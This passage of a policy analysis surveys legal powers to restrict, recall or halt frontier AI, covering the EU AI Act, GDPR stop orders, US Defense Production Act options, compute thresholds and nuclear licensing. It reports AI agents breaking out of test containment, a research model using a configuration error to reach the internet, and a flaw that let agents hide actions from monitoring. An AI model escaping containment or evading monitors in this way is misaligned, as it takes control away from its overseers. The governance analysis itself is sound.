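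Events in Austin, Texas, showed the weakness of this approach. Waymo cars there repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while the buses were running, but Waymo refused, saying it had improved the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem, and in January 2026, after further violations, the NTSB opened its own investigation. A regulator that could require proof of the repair before the cars returned would have been more likely to discover that the first update had not worked.

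### How much of this frontier AI has

Regulators knew where the aircraft were. At the time of the second crash, 59 airlines were operating 387 MAX aircraft, including 74 in the United States. The developer of a hosted model has even more control over its copies, but nobody has a list of the copies of an open-weight model. Even with a hosted model, officials may not know which other companies' products depend on it, so stopping the model is easier than predicting what else will stop working.

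Airlines and driverless-car companies must also report serious accidents to the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose part of this duty on frontier AI developers. But a plane crash is public within hours, whereas a model may help someone plan an attack without leaving any visible sign that it was involved. Reporting rules do little good if the developer does not notice the incident.

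Compared with aviation, the biggest gap in AI oversight is probably the lack of an independent investigator. The NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor sells them, so it can blame the FAA or Boeing without having to defend its own earlier decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but it has no comparable duty to investigate AI accidents and publish what it finds. In the dispute over Fable, the public had to choose between the company's account and the government's. An investigator with access to Amazon's report and both versions of the safeguards could have settled much of that disagreement.

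A defined repair is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Anthropic could show that its new classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported, much as Cruise could test how a car behaved after one kind of crash, but it could not show that the classifier would block the next technique. Aviation regulators also accept some uncertainty about future failures, but they have decades of accident rates to help them judge how much remains. A regulator that required similar confidence before allowing a frontier model back into use might keep it suspended indefinitely, so the order would need to specify a test that the developer can pass.

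## European powers to restrict, withdraw or recall AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine a developer that refuses its request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. As of early December, it was not known to have made such a request. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data-protection authority got ChatGPT switched off across the country within about a day.

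### From an alert to a recall

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, acting through its AI Office under Articles 90 to 94.

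The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, which means 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can act without one.

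Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its API or to its source code. Before August 2026, access depended on the developer's goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. The New Indian Express'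 *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the June export controls made access harder and that the EU waited months to test Mythos. A US order to stop a model's release can therefore delay tests that the EU may need before issuing its own order.

Article 93 covers the measures themselves. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request three things "where necessary and appropriate":

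- steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as technical documentation;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Lutnick also ended the dispute over Fable with commitments. However, Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research would probably not qualify under Article 93, because it would not reduce any risk from the model.

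Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act before the provider responds, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In principle, the Commission could request a withdrawal as quickly as Lutnick stopped Fable, though it would have to give its reasons.

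### What the Commission has to show

The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern", and no court has yet considered the phrase. A concern is less than a finding of probable harm, so the Commission should not have to show that a disaster is more likely than not. It does need evidence from an evaluation. If the AI Office's testers got a model to plan a workable attack on a power grid, that would presumably be enough, even if they could not estimate how often criminals would manage the same. Missing information alone probably would not be enough, although the FDA can put a drug trial on hold for that reason. A court might accept somewhat weaker evidence if it interpreted the phrase in light of the precautionary principle.

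Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting mitigation measures, but not before requesting a recall. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted an easier test for the harsher measure. The general EU principle of proportionality partly closes this gap, because the Commission would have to show that no milder measure would work, which would be difficult without testing the model. Except in an emergency, the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first.

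### Why a request binds

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with a request under Article 93. It can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading information.

These articles still do not let the Commission disable a model or order anyone else to block it, a limit reflected in the word "request". A provider willing to risk the fine could keep the model on sale during the case.

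Such a case could take a long time. In the first cases under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, the Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta. The AI Act implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 lets providers see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A draft of that regulation provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) summarises the adopted version and lists rights of defence, access to the file and limitation periods, but not interim measures, so the Commission may have dropped them.

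Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness.

### Models that are not on the market

The Commission's powers are least certain over models that are still in training or used only inside the company, and statements from the Commission and its officials differ. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

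Under the first answer, a developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly may already be breaking the law. Under the second, the developer is legally safe until something escapes, by which time the Commission cannot prevent the first break-in.

The Act's text gives some support to both readings. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a provider can hardly do that if its duties begin at launch. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but an agent's unplanned break-in over the internet fits that term poorly, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

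Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product goes on the market.

Even if the duties apply before release, most of the stop powers do not suit an unreleased model. A provider cannot withdraw or recall a model that it has never supplied. A request to restrict supply might hold back an imminent European launch, but it would not stop the developer's own staff from using the model. The Commission would have to rely on mitigation instead. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that this could include cutting a model's internet access until its provider has solved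 the safety problems. That would have been sensible for the models that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but the Commission would first need an evaluation, which requires access to the unreleased model.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office was already holding informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins before its powers took effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such talks the Office's "first tool of choice". Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

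The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

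The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that in October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more specific information about the break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Act scientific panel helped write the main questions, which the European Commission lists in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*: every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had since changed.

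The replies reportedly arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission argues this and the companies contest it, a court may have to decide how far the Act applies before a model is released.

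Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, there were still no formal proceedings. This suggests that a contested evaluation would be slow. It is little guide to how the Commission would handle an emergency, because the break-ins were over and nothing was left to switch off. The New Indian Express puts the AI Office's staff at around 125. An earlier Agence Europe article, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counted only 40 people working on AI safety. The Commission also has to consider the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

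### National orders against high-risk systems

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, including those on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI used as a safety part in a machine or medical device.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority must itself take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. Under Article 93, by contrast, the Commission would have to rely on a fine to make the company comply.

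The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If anyone objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide. If the Commission approves the measure, it is extended across the EU. If not, the country must lift it. For AI practices that the Act bans, the deadlines are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide.

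The national ban can stay in force during the dispute. The drug Makena stayed on sale for 30 months while its manufacturer contested withdrawal, but an AI company contesting a national ban would lose sales in that country and so have good reason to settle quickly. The drawback is that a single mistaken authority could keep a harmless product off its country's market for half a year.

Article 80 applies when a provider has classed its own system as not high-risk and the authority disagrees. Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Drafters of AI law elsewhere could usefully copy Article 82, since officials cannot foresee every danger when they write the requirements.

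For now, national authorities have little to enforce through this procedure because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the main ones by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. Authorities can still act on banned practices. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

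The national route also does not cover most of the best-known chatbots, because the AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### How privacy law stopped ChatGPT

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot must process what its users type, so an order against processing their data amounts to an order to stop serving them. Privacy regulators have used their powers against three well-known chatbots.

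| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Grok in Ireland, 2024 | DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | No valid legal basis for training on personal data, too little information for users, inaccurate answers, no age check | An urgent need to protect users' rights over posts used for training | Inadequate answers about what data the company collected, why, and where it stored them |
| Time to take effect | About a day | Within days, through a promise in court | Immediate on paper; the app had left Italian app stores a day earlier |
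| Conditions for return | A published list, with deadlines | None; the company gave up use of the data | No published list |
| Could users still get access? | Only by disguising their location | Yes | Yes, through the website, existing copies of the app and the open weights |

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used for training, offer a way to correct or delete false statements about them, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The Garante allowed OpenAI until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check.

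This gave the company a list it could work through, unlike Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. Most of the items concerned notices, forms and settings, which a company can change in weeks and an official can check by visiting the website.

Some people in Italy got round the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for tools to bypass the block increased. Someone planning a cyberattack would presumably use such tools too, so blocking a system in one country does little to stop a determined user.

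In December 2024, almost 21 months after the stop order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after the same investigation. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later, so OpenAI may never pay it. The stop order, by contrast, led to changes in the service within a month.

### DeepSeek and Grok

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and whether the data were stored in China. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The website remained reachable, and the regulator had little leverage over a company with no European office.

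Officials can put pressure on intermediaries instead. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Removal could make the app harder to find, but not the model, because DeepSeek had published its weights and other companies were already hosting them. This matters less for privacy, since someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to China, which was the Garante's main concern. But local copies would be the most dangerous ones if the concern were that the model could help someone build a weapon.

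In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X, the social media company, from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. The Commission used an Irish provision that lets it go to court when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Within days X promised to suspend its use of posts it had been processing since 7 May, and in September it made the promise permanent. Grok stayed available throughout. The published terms did not settle what would happen to versions of the model already trained on the posts.

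None of these three actions depended on how capable the model was. A privacy regulator can stop an otherwise harmless chatbot for mishandling personal data, but it cannot act against a model solely because the model has alarming hacking skills.

The Italian route has also become more limited since 2023. OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU, so each country's regulator could act against it directly. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. Another country's regulator can still order an urgent halt on its own territory, but for no more than three months unless the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, backs a longer one.

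## Halting a training run

Most powers to stop an AI system depend on something a developer does with a model, such as selling it, exporting it or offering it to users. A developer in the middle of training has done none of these things, and may not have told anyone outside the company about the run. To stop the run, an official needs a law that covers private research on the developer's own computers, and a way to find out about it.

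The largest training runs are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that by 2030 a single run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. But developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' requests, so a satellite picture of a busy data centre does not show whether it is training a model.

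Waiting until a model is released to intervene is not always safe. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access before any customer had used the model.

### What existing American law can reach

The strongest candidate is probably the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could steer industry towards national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in his 2023 executive order on AI to make developers report large training runs and their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Officials can learn from such reports that a run exists, but the reports give them no power to stop it.

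Title I of the DPA goes further by letting the President put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI describes two ways to use these powers against a training run. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or it could order developers that didn't meet them to do different work first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government running its own AI project could take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

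These would be strained uses of the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President can use Title I only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A government might be able to make that finding if it wanted chips for its own project, but it would have much more difficulty if it wanted them to stand idle.

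Presidents have also mostly used the DPA to increase supplies, such as masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 22 October 2026 Trump invoked it to make funding available for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. LawAI found that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

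Most of the DPA is temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The current extension appears to end on 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap spending law signed in September expires that day, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had included a DPA extension in its August draft of that law. A House bill that left committee on a 41–0 vote would renew the Act for five years but allow the President to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

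Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire, lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast their training runs may grow. Section 708 cannot make any company join, but it would reduce the antitrust risk for rivals that wanted to stop together.

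The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate or prohibit only dealings that involve a foreign country or its nationals, and only after declaring an emergency that arises at least substantially abroad. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not let the President impose tariffs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the decision rests on the difference between regulating imports and taxing them. An order forbidding a foreign company to rent American computers would be a prohibition, not a tax, so the ruling should not bar it.

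An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to halt an American company's training run at home would be harder to defend, because the run may involve no foreign party. Chief Justice Roberts also counted the novelty of the tariffs against the government, writing that "until now no President has read IEEPA to confer such power", as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). No President has used the Act to stop domestic AI research either.

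IEEPA is better suited to cloud computing. Biden's order used it as the basis for a rule, proposed in January 2024, that would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model that could help with cyberattacks.

Export controls on chips have a similar reach. They can slow training in China, and since November 2026 they have also covered some chips in data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese companies. The Commerce Department can extend them to a new case immediately by sending an is-informed letter. But a developer that trains in Texas on chips it already owns exports nothing. At most, a licence requirement on the model weights could keep its foreign employees from working on the run. That would slow some companies badly but not stop them.

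Two less likely tools remain. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act is the only one that might let officials close a data centre directly, but it was written for radio equipment that could serve as a navigational aid, and no President has used it. The government could also write limits on training into its contracts. A developer could avoid those limits by giving up federal work, unless the government also barred its contractors from dealing with that developer.

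AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the government could require companies to slow frontier development "today with essentially no further preparation". This is plausible in practice, since there are only a few companies and officials know where to find them, but it is legally doubtful. One commenter on the post objected that no statute mentions training runs, and that using the DPA to make data centres produce less would reverse the Act's purpose. Another pointed out that Congress can pass a law within days in an emergency, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The FRONTIER Act, which covers development as well as release, would fill this gap in the law if Congress passed it.

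### Counting operations

Legislators who regulate training have to define which runs a law covers before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. They have mostly used a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations above which a run is covered. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate the total in advance. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

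6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

just over the European threshold.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. With 100,000 chips, reaching 10²⁶ would take about 29 days.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. According to the same paper, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 20,000 times the EU threshold, is possible by 2030. Neither law capped the computation used in training. Crossing the threshold triggers extra duties in the EU, and in the United States it triggered a duty to report.

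In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to make the threshold a limit that training runs may not exceed. They prefer counting operations to testing for dangerous abilities, because a test can only find the dangers its designers thought of. Like De Mooy, they expect better algorithms to make any fixed number out of date.

If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, which would put it under the European threshold as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one with less computing. This is sensible, but the change would always come late, because someone has to train the more efficient model before the experts can react.

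Splitting a run between sites, as Google did in 2023 with its first Gemini Ultra model, causes a different problem. Legally it changes nothing, because the total computation is the same wherever the chips are, but officials often have to rely on what they can see at each site. Regulators have also used a second threshold, for the speed of a computing cluster, often 10²⁰ operations a second. (A cluster that fast could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days if every chip ran at its peak.) Five sites that each reached 3 × 10¹⁹ would all be below that threshold, though their combined speed would be 1.5 × 10²⁰. Likewise, if a developer rented equal shares of a 10²⁶ run from four cloud companies, each company would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

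The developer would still be breaking a law that applied to the whole run, but proving it would require linking the sites through contracts, network traffic and the company's own records.

### What a working halt needs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help governments stop dangerous AI work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The paper rates 15 measures as highly ready, 12 as needing significant effort, and 8 as lacking even a working prototype. A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains, and governments have not adopted many of the measures rated high.

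| Step | Technical readiness, by Barnett and colleagues' ratings | In place in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | High for tracking shipments; low for chips that report their own location | US licences for some chip exports; no international register |
| Make developers report | High | Duties in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Inspect data centres | High | No US inspection programme for training runs |
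| Build limits into the chips | Low | Proposals only |
| Let rival states check each other | High for confirming that a chip factory has closed; low for checking controls inside new chips | A US–China dialogue, with no agreement on inspections |

Each step depends on the earlier ones. Inspectors cannot visit a data centre they do not know about, and a developer's report is of little use if nobody can compare it with the chips and electricity at the site. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to tax, where a government needs a tax code, a way to collect the money and audits to catch people who cheat.

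Limits built into the chips would make the system depend less on inspectors. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence code, or it could exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. Either limit would make a large unauthorised run difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that such measures are not ready to use, and chips already sold would not have them.

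For now, the halts that are easiest to check are also the least selective. If every chip in a building is off, inspectors can confirm it from the power supply, but hospitals and businesses that rely on models in that building lose access to them. To forbid training while allowing ordinary use, inspectors would have to distinguish the two on the same machines. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to devote all their computing to outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would need deep access to the company to check this, and would have to watch for a developer that got a friendly customer to generate training data and send it back.

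Barnett and colleagues also consider a halt to the production of advanced chips. They cite forecasts that the world's supply of AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030. Only a few dozen very large factories make the chips, so rival governments could easily see whether those factories were running. A halt would not affect chips already in use, so it would delay future models while today's largest developers kept using the chips they have.

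### A treaty between rivals

A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement to deal with this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allowed runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would be monitored. Members would also ban research that brought the world closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

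A cluster too small to monitor could not easily break the ban, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the speed used above. The draft is far stricter than any existing law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 20 times as much computing as the draft would permit. Existing models could stay in use, so the public would keep much of the benefit AI already offers but give up any that better models might bring.

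Those lost benefits are one objection. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, says a slowdown could delay benefits such as economic growth and cures for disease. Another objection is the amount of surveillance required. A limit on computing would weaken as methods improved, so governments would have to control research as well. The measures Barnett and colleagues list include tracking where leading researchers are and monitoring their computers. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. This may be the most serious objection, because it would remain even if every member kept its promises.

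The members also have little trust in each other. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set up on-site inspections of each other's nuclear weapons only in 1988, after decades of negotiation and with an unusually willing Soviet leader. Chips are in some ways harder to inspect than missiles, since a data centre has thousands of legitimate uses. MIRI's researchers say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

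Smaller steps could still make a later agreement possible. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls for chip tracking and an international chip register. The Institute for Progress wants the government and industry to build a data centre where every use of the chips can be verified, and to use the US–China dialogue to prepare for checks. These steps would cost little compared with a halt, and they would help enforce export controls even if no treaty followed.

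### What the companies stopped in 2026

Governments lacked a clear power to halt training, but developers halted some of it themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to reward success. The two-week pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

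OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability as reasons for slowing training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company had also moved resources to safety work.

Anthropic stopped a narrower set of activities. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

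OpenAI's second pause followed the research model's escape to the internet in September. The pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when the company restarted reinforcement learning and let its staff use frontier models again, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The announcement's phrase "internal inference" suggests that customers could use the released models throughout. During the pause, OpenAI kept some agents running to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of their restricted environments, which the company then closed. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access.

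The pauses show that a developer can stop one stage of training and leave the rest of its business running. This greatly reduces C, the cost of delay in the earlier formula, so a lower risk is enough to justify a halt. The pauses also show that an order would need to specify the right activities and triggers. An order against large new pre-training runs would not have covered the reinforcement learning and internal use that OpenAI stopped, and a compute threshold would not have caught a configuration error.

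OpenAI's training halt doesn't show how a company would behave under a long halt, or one it disagreed with. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and disclosed the restart only on 23 October. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

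### Slowing training instead of stopping it

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research and so speed up the development of their own successors. They asked for the ability to slow down, but did not call for an immediate pause.

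The Institute for Progress finds some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating this research. It is less sure how much automation would speed up progress, and notes that independent measurements up to August showed no recent acceleration. It therefore proposes that officials decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous. If a developer did such research, its computing power would shift to serving customers or to safety work. AI progress under this rule could still be faster than it is today.

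AI Futures Project describes a stricter version, in which developers would spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they had to publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to stop cheating, since a company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would give its competitors the results. Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

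AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk, based on safety cases, the best option in principle. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Outside assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk it poses over a coming period, and the government would require that risk to stay below a set level. This rewards a company for making a model safer, whereas a limit on computing slows careful and careless developers alike.

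Somebody still has to decide what "acceptably low" means. AI Futures Project, which stresses its uncertainty, gives an example in which imaginary assessors estimate a 75% chance of AI systems irreversibly taking control if development goes at full speed. They estimate that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. With three leading companies, each could then run a risk of about 1% a month. If these risks were independent, the chance of a disaster would reach 40% after about 17 months. AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high" and defends it only as an improvement on what would otherwise happen. The figures are illustrative, but a real assessor whose estimate was off by a factor of ten could approve a reckless run or block a harmless one.

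The assessors would also need access that the company could not withdraw when their findings would cost it money. Officials have more room for favouritism when they judge risk than when they enforce a limit on computing, which applies to every large developer in the same way. AI Futures Project accepts that a hostile government could abuse safety cases more easily.

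## How nuclear plants are shut down, and who pays

No US official has a clear power to halt an AI training run, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop a nuclear plant before construction, before it starts up, or at any time while it is running. Even so, the NRC has hesitated to use this power. Germany's government moved much faster in 2011, but the courts found its shutdown unlawful. In 2021 it agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion, though not for that shutdown.

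### Licences and immediate orders

Under the traditional procedure in *10 C.F.R. Part 2*, a company needs a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. It can instead apply for a combined licence. With two separate permissions, officials can leave some safety questions until after construction starts. But by the second decision the company has spent most of the money, which makes refusal harder. An AI law on the same pattern would require one approval before a large training run and another before anyone used the model, and the second would be harder to refuse for the same reason.

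The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a running plant by changing, suspending or revoking its licence. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, it must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind the order. The company must answer under oath within 20 days and can demand a hearing. The order can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the company broke the rules wilfully.

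A company that wants to restart before the hearing can ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect. It must offer evidence that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have five days to respond, and must persuade the officer that they had "adequate evidence", which is probably a lower standard than "more likely than not". The officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer sides with the company, the plant stays shut until the commissioners decide.

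Pilots and aircraft makers are better protected than nuclear plant operators because a separate board must rule within five days on whether an emergency exists. The NRC's presiding officer only has to decide "expeditiously", and the decision stays inside the agency. But the NRC must state its facts and defend them, which the Commerce Secretary did not have to do when he sent his first letter to Anthropic.

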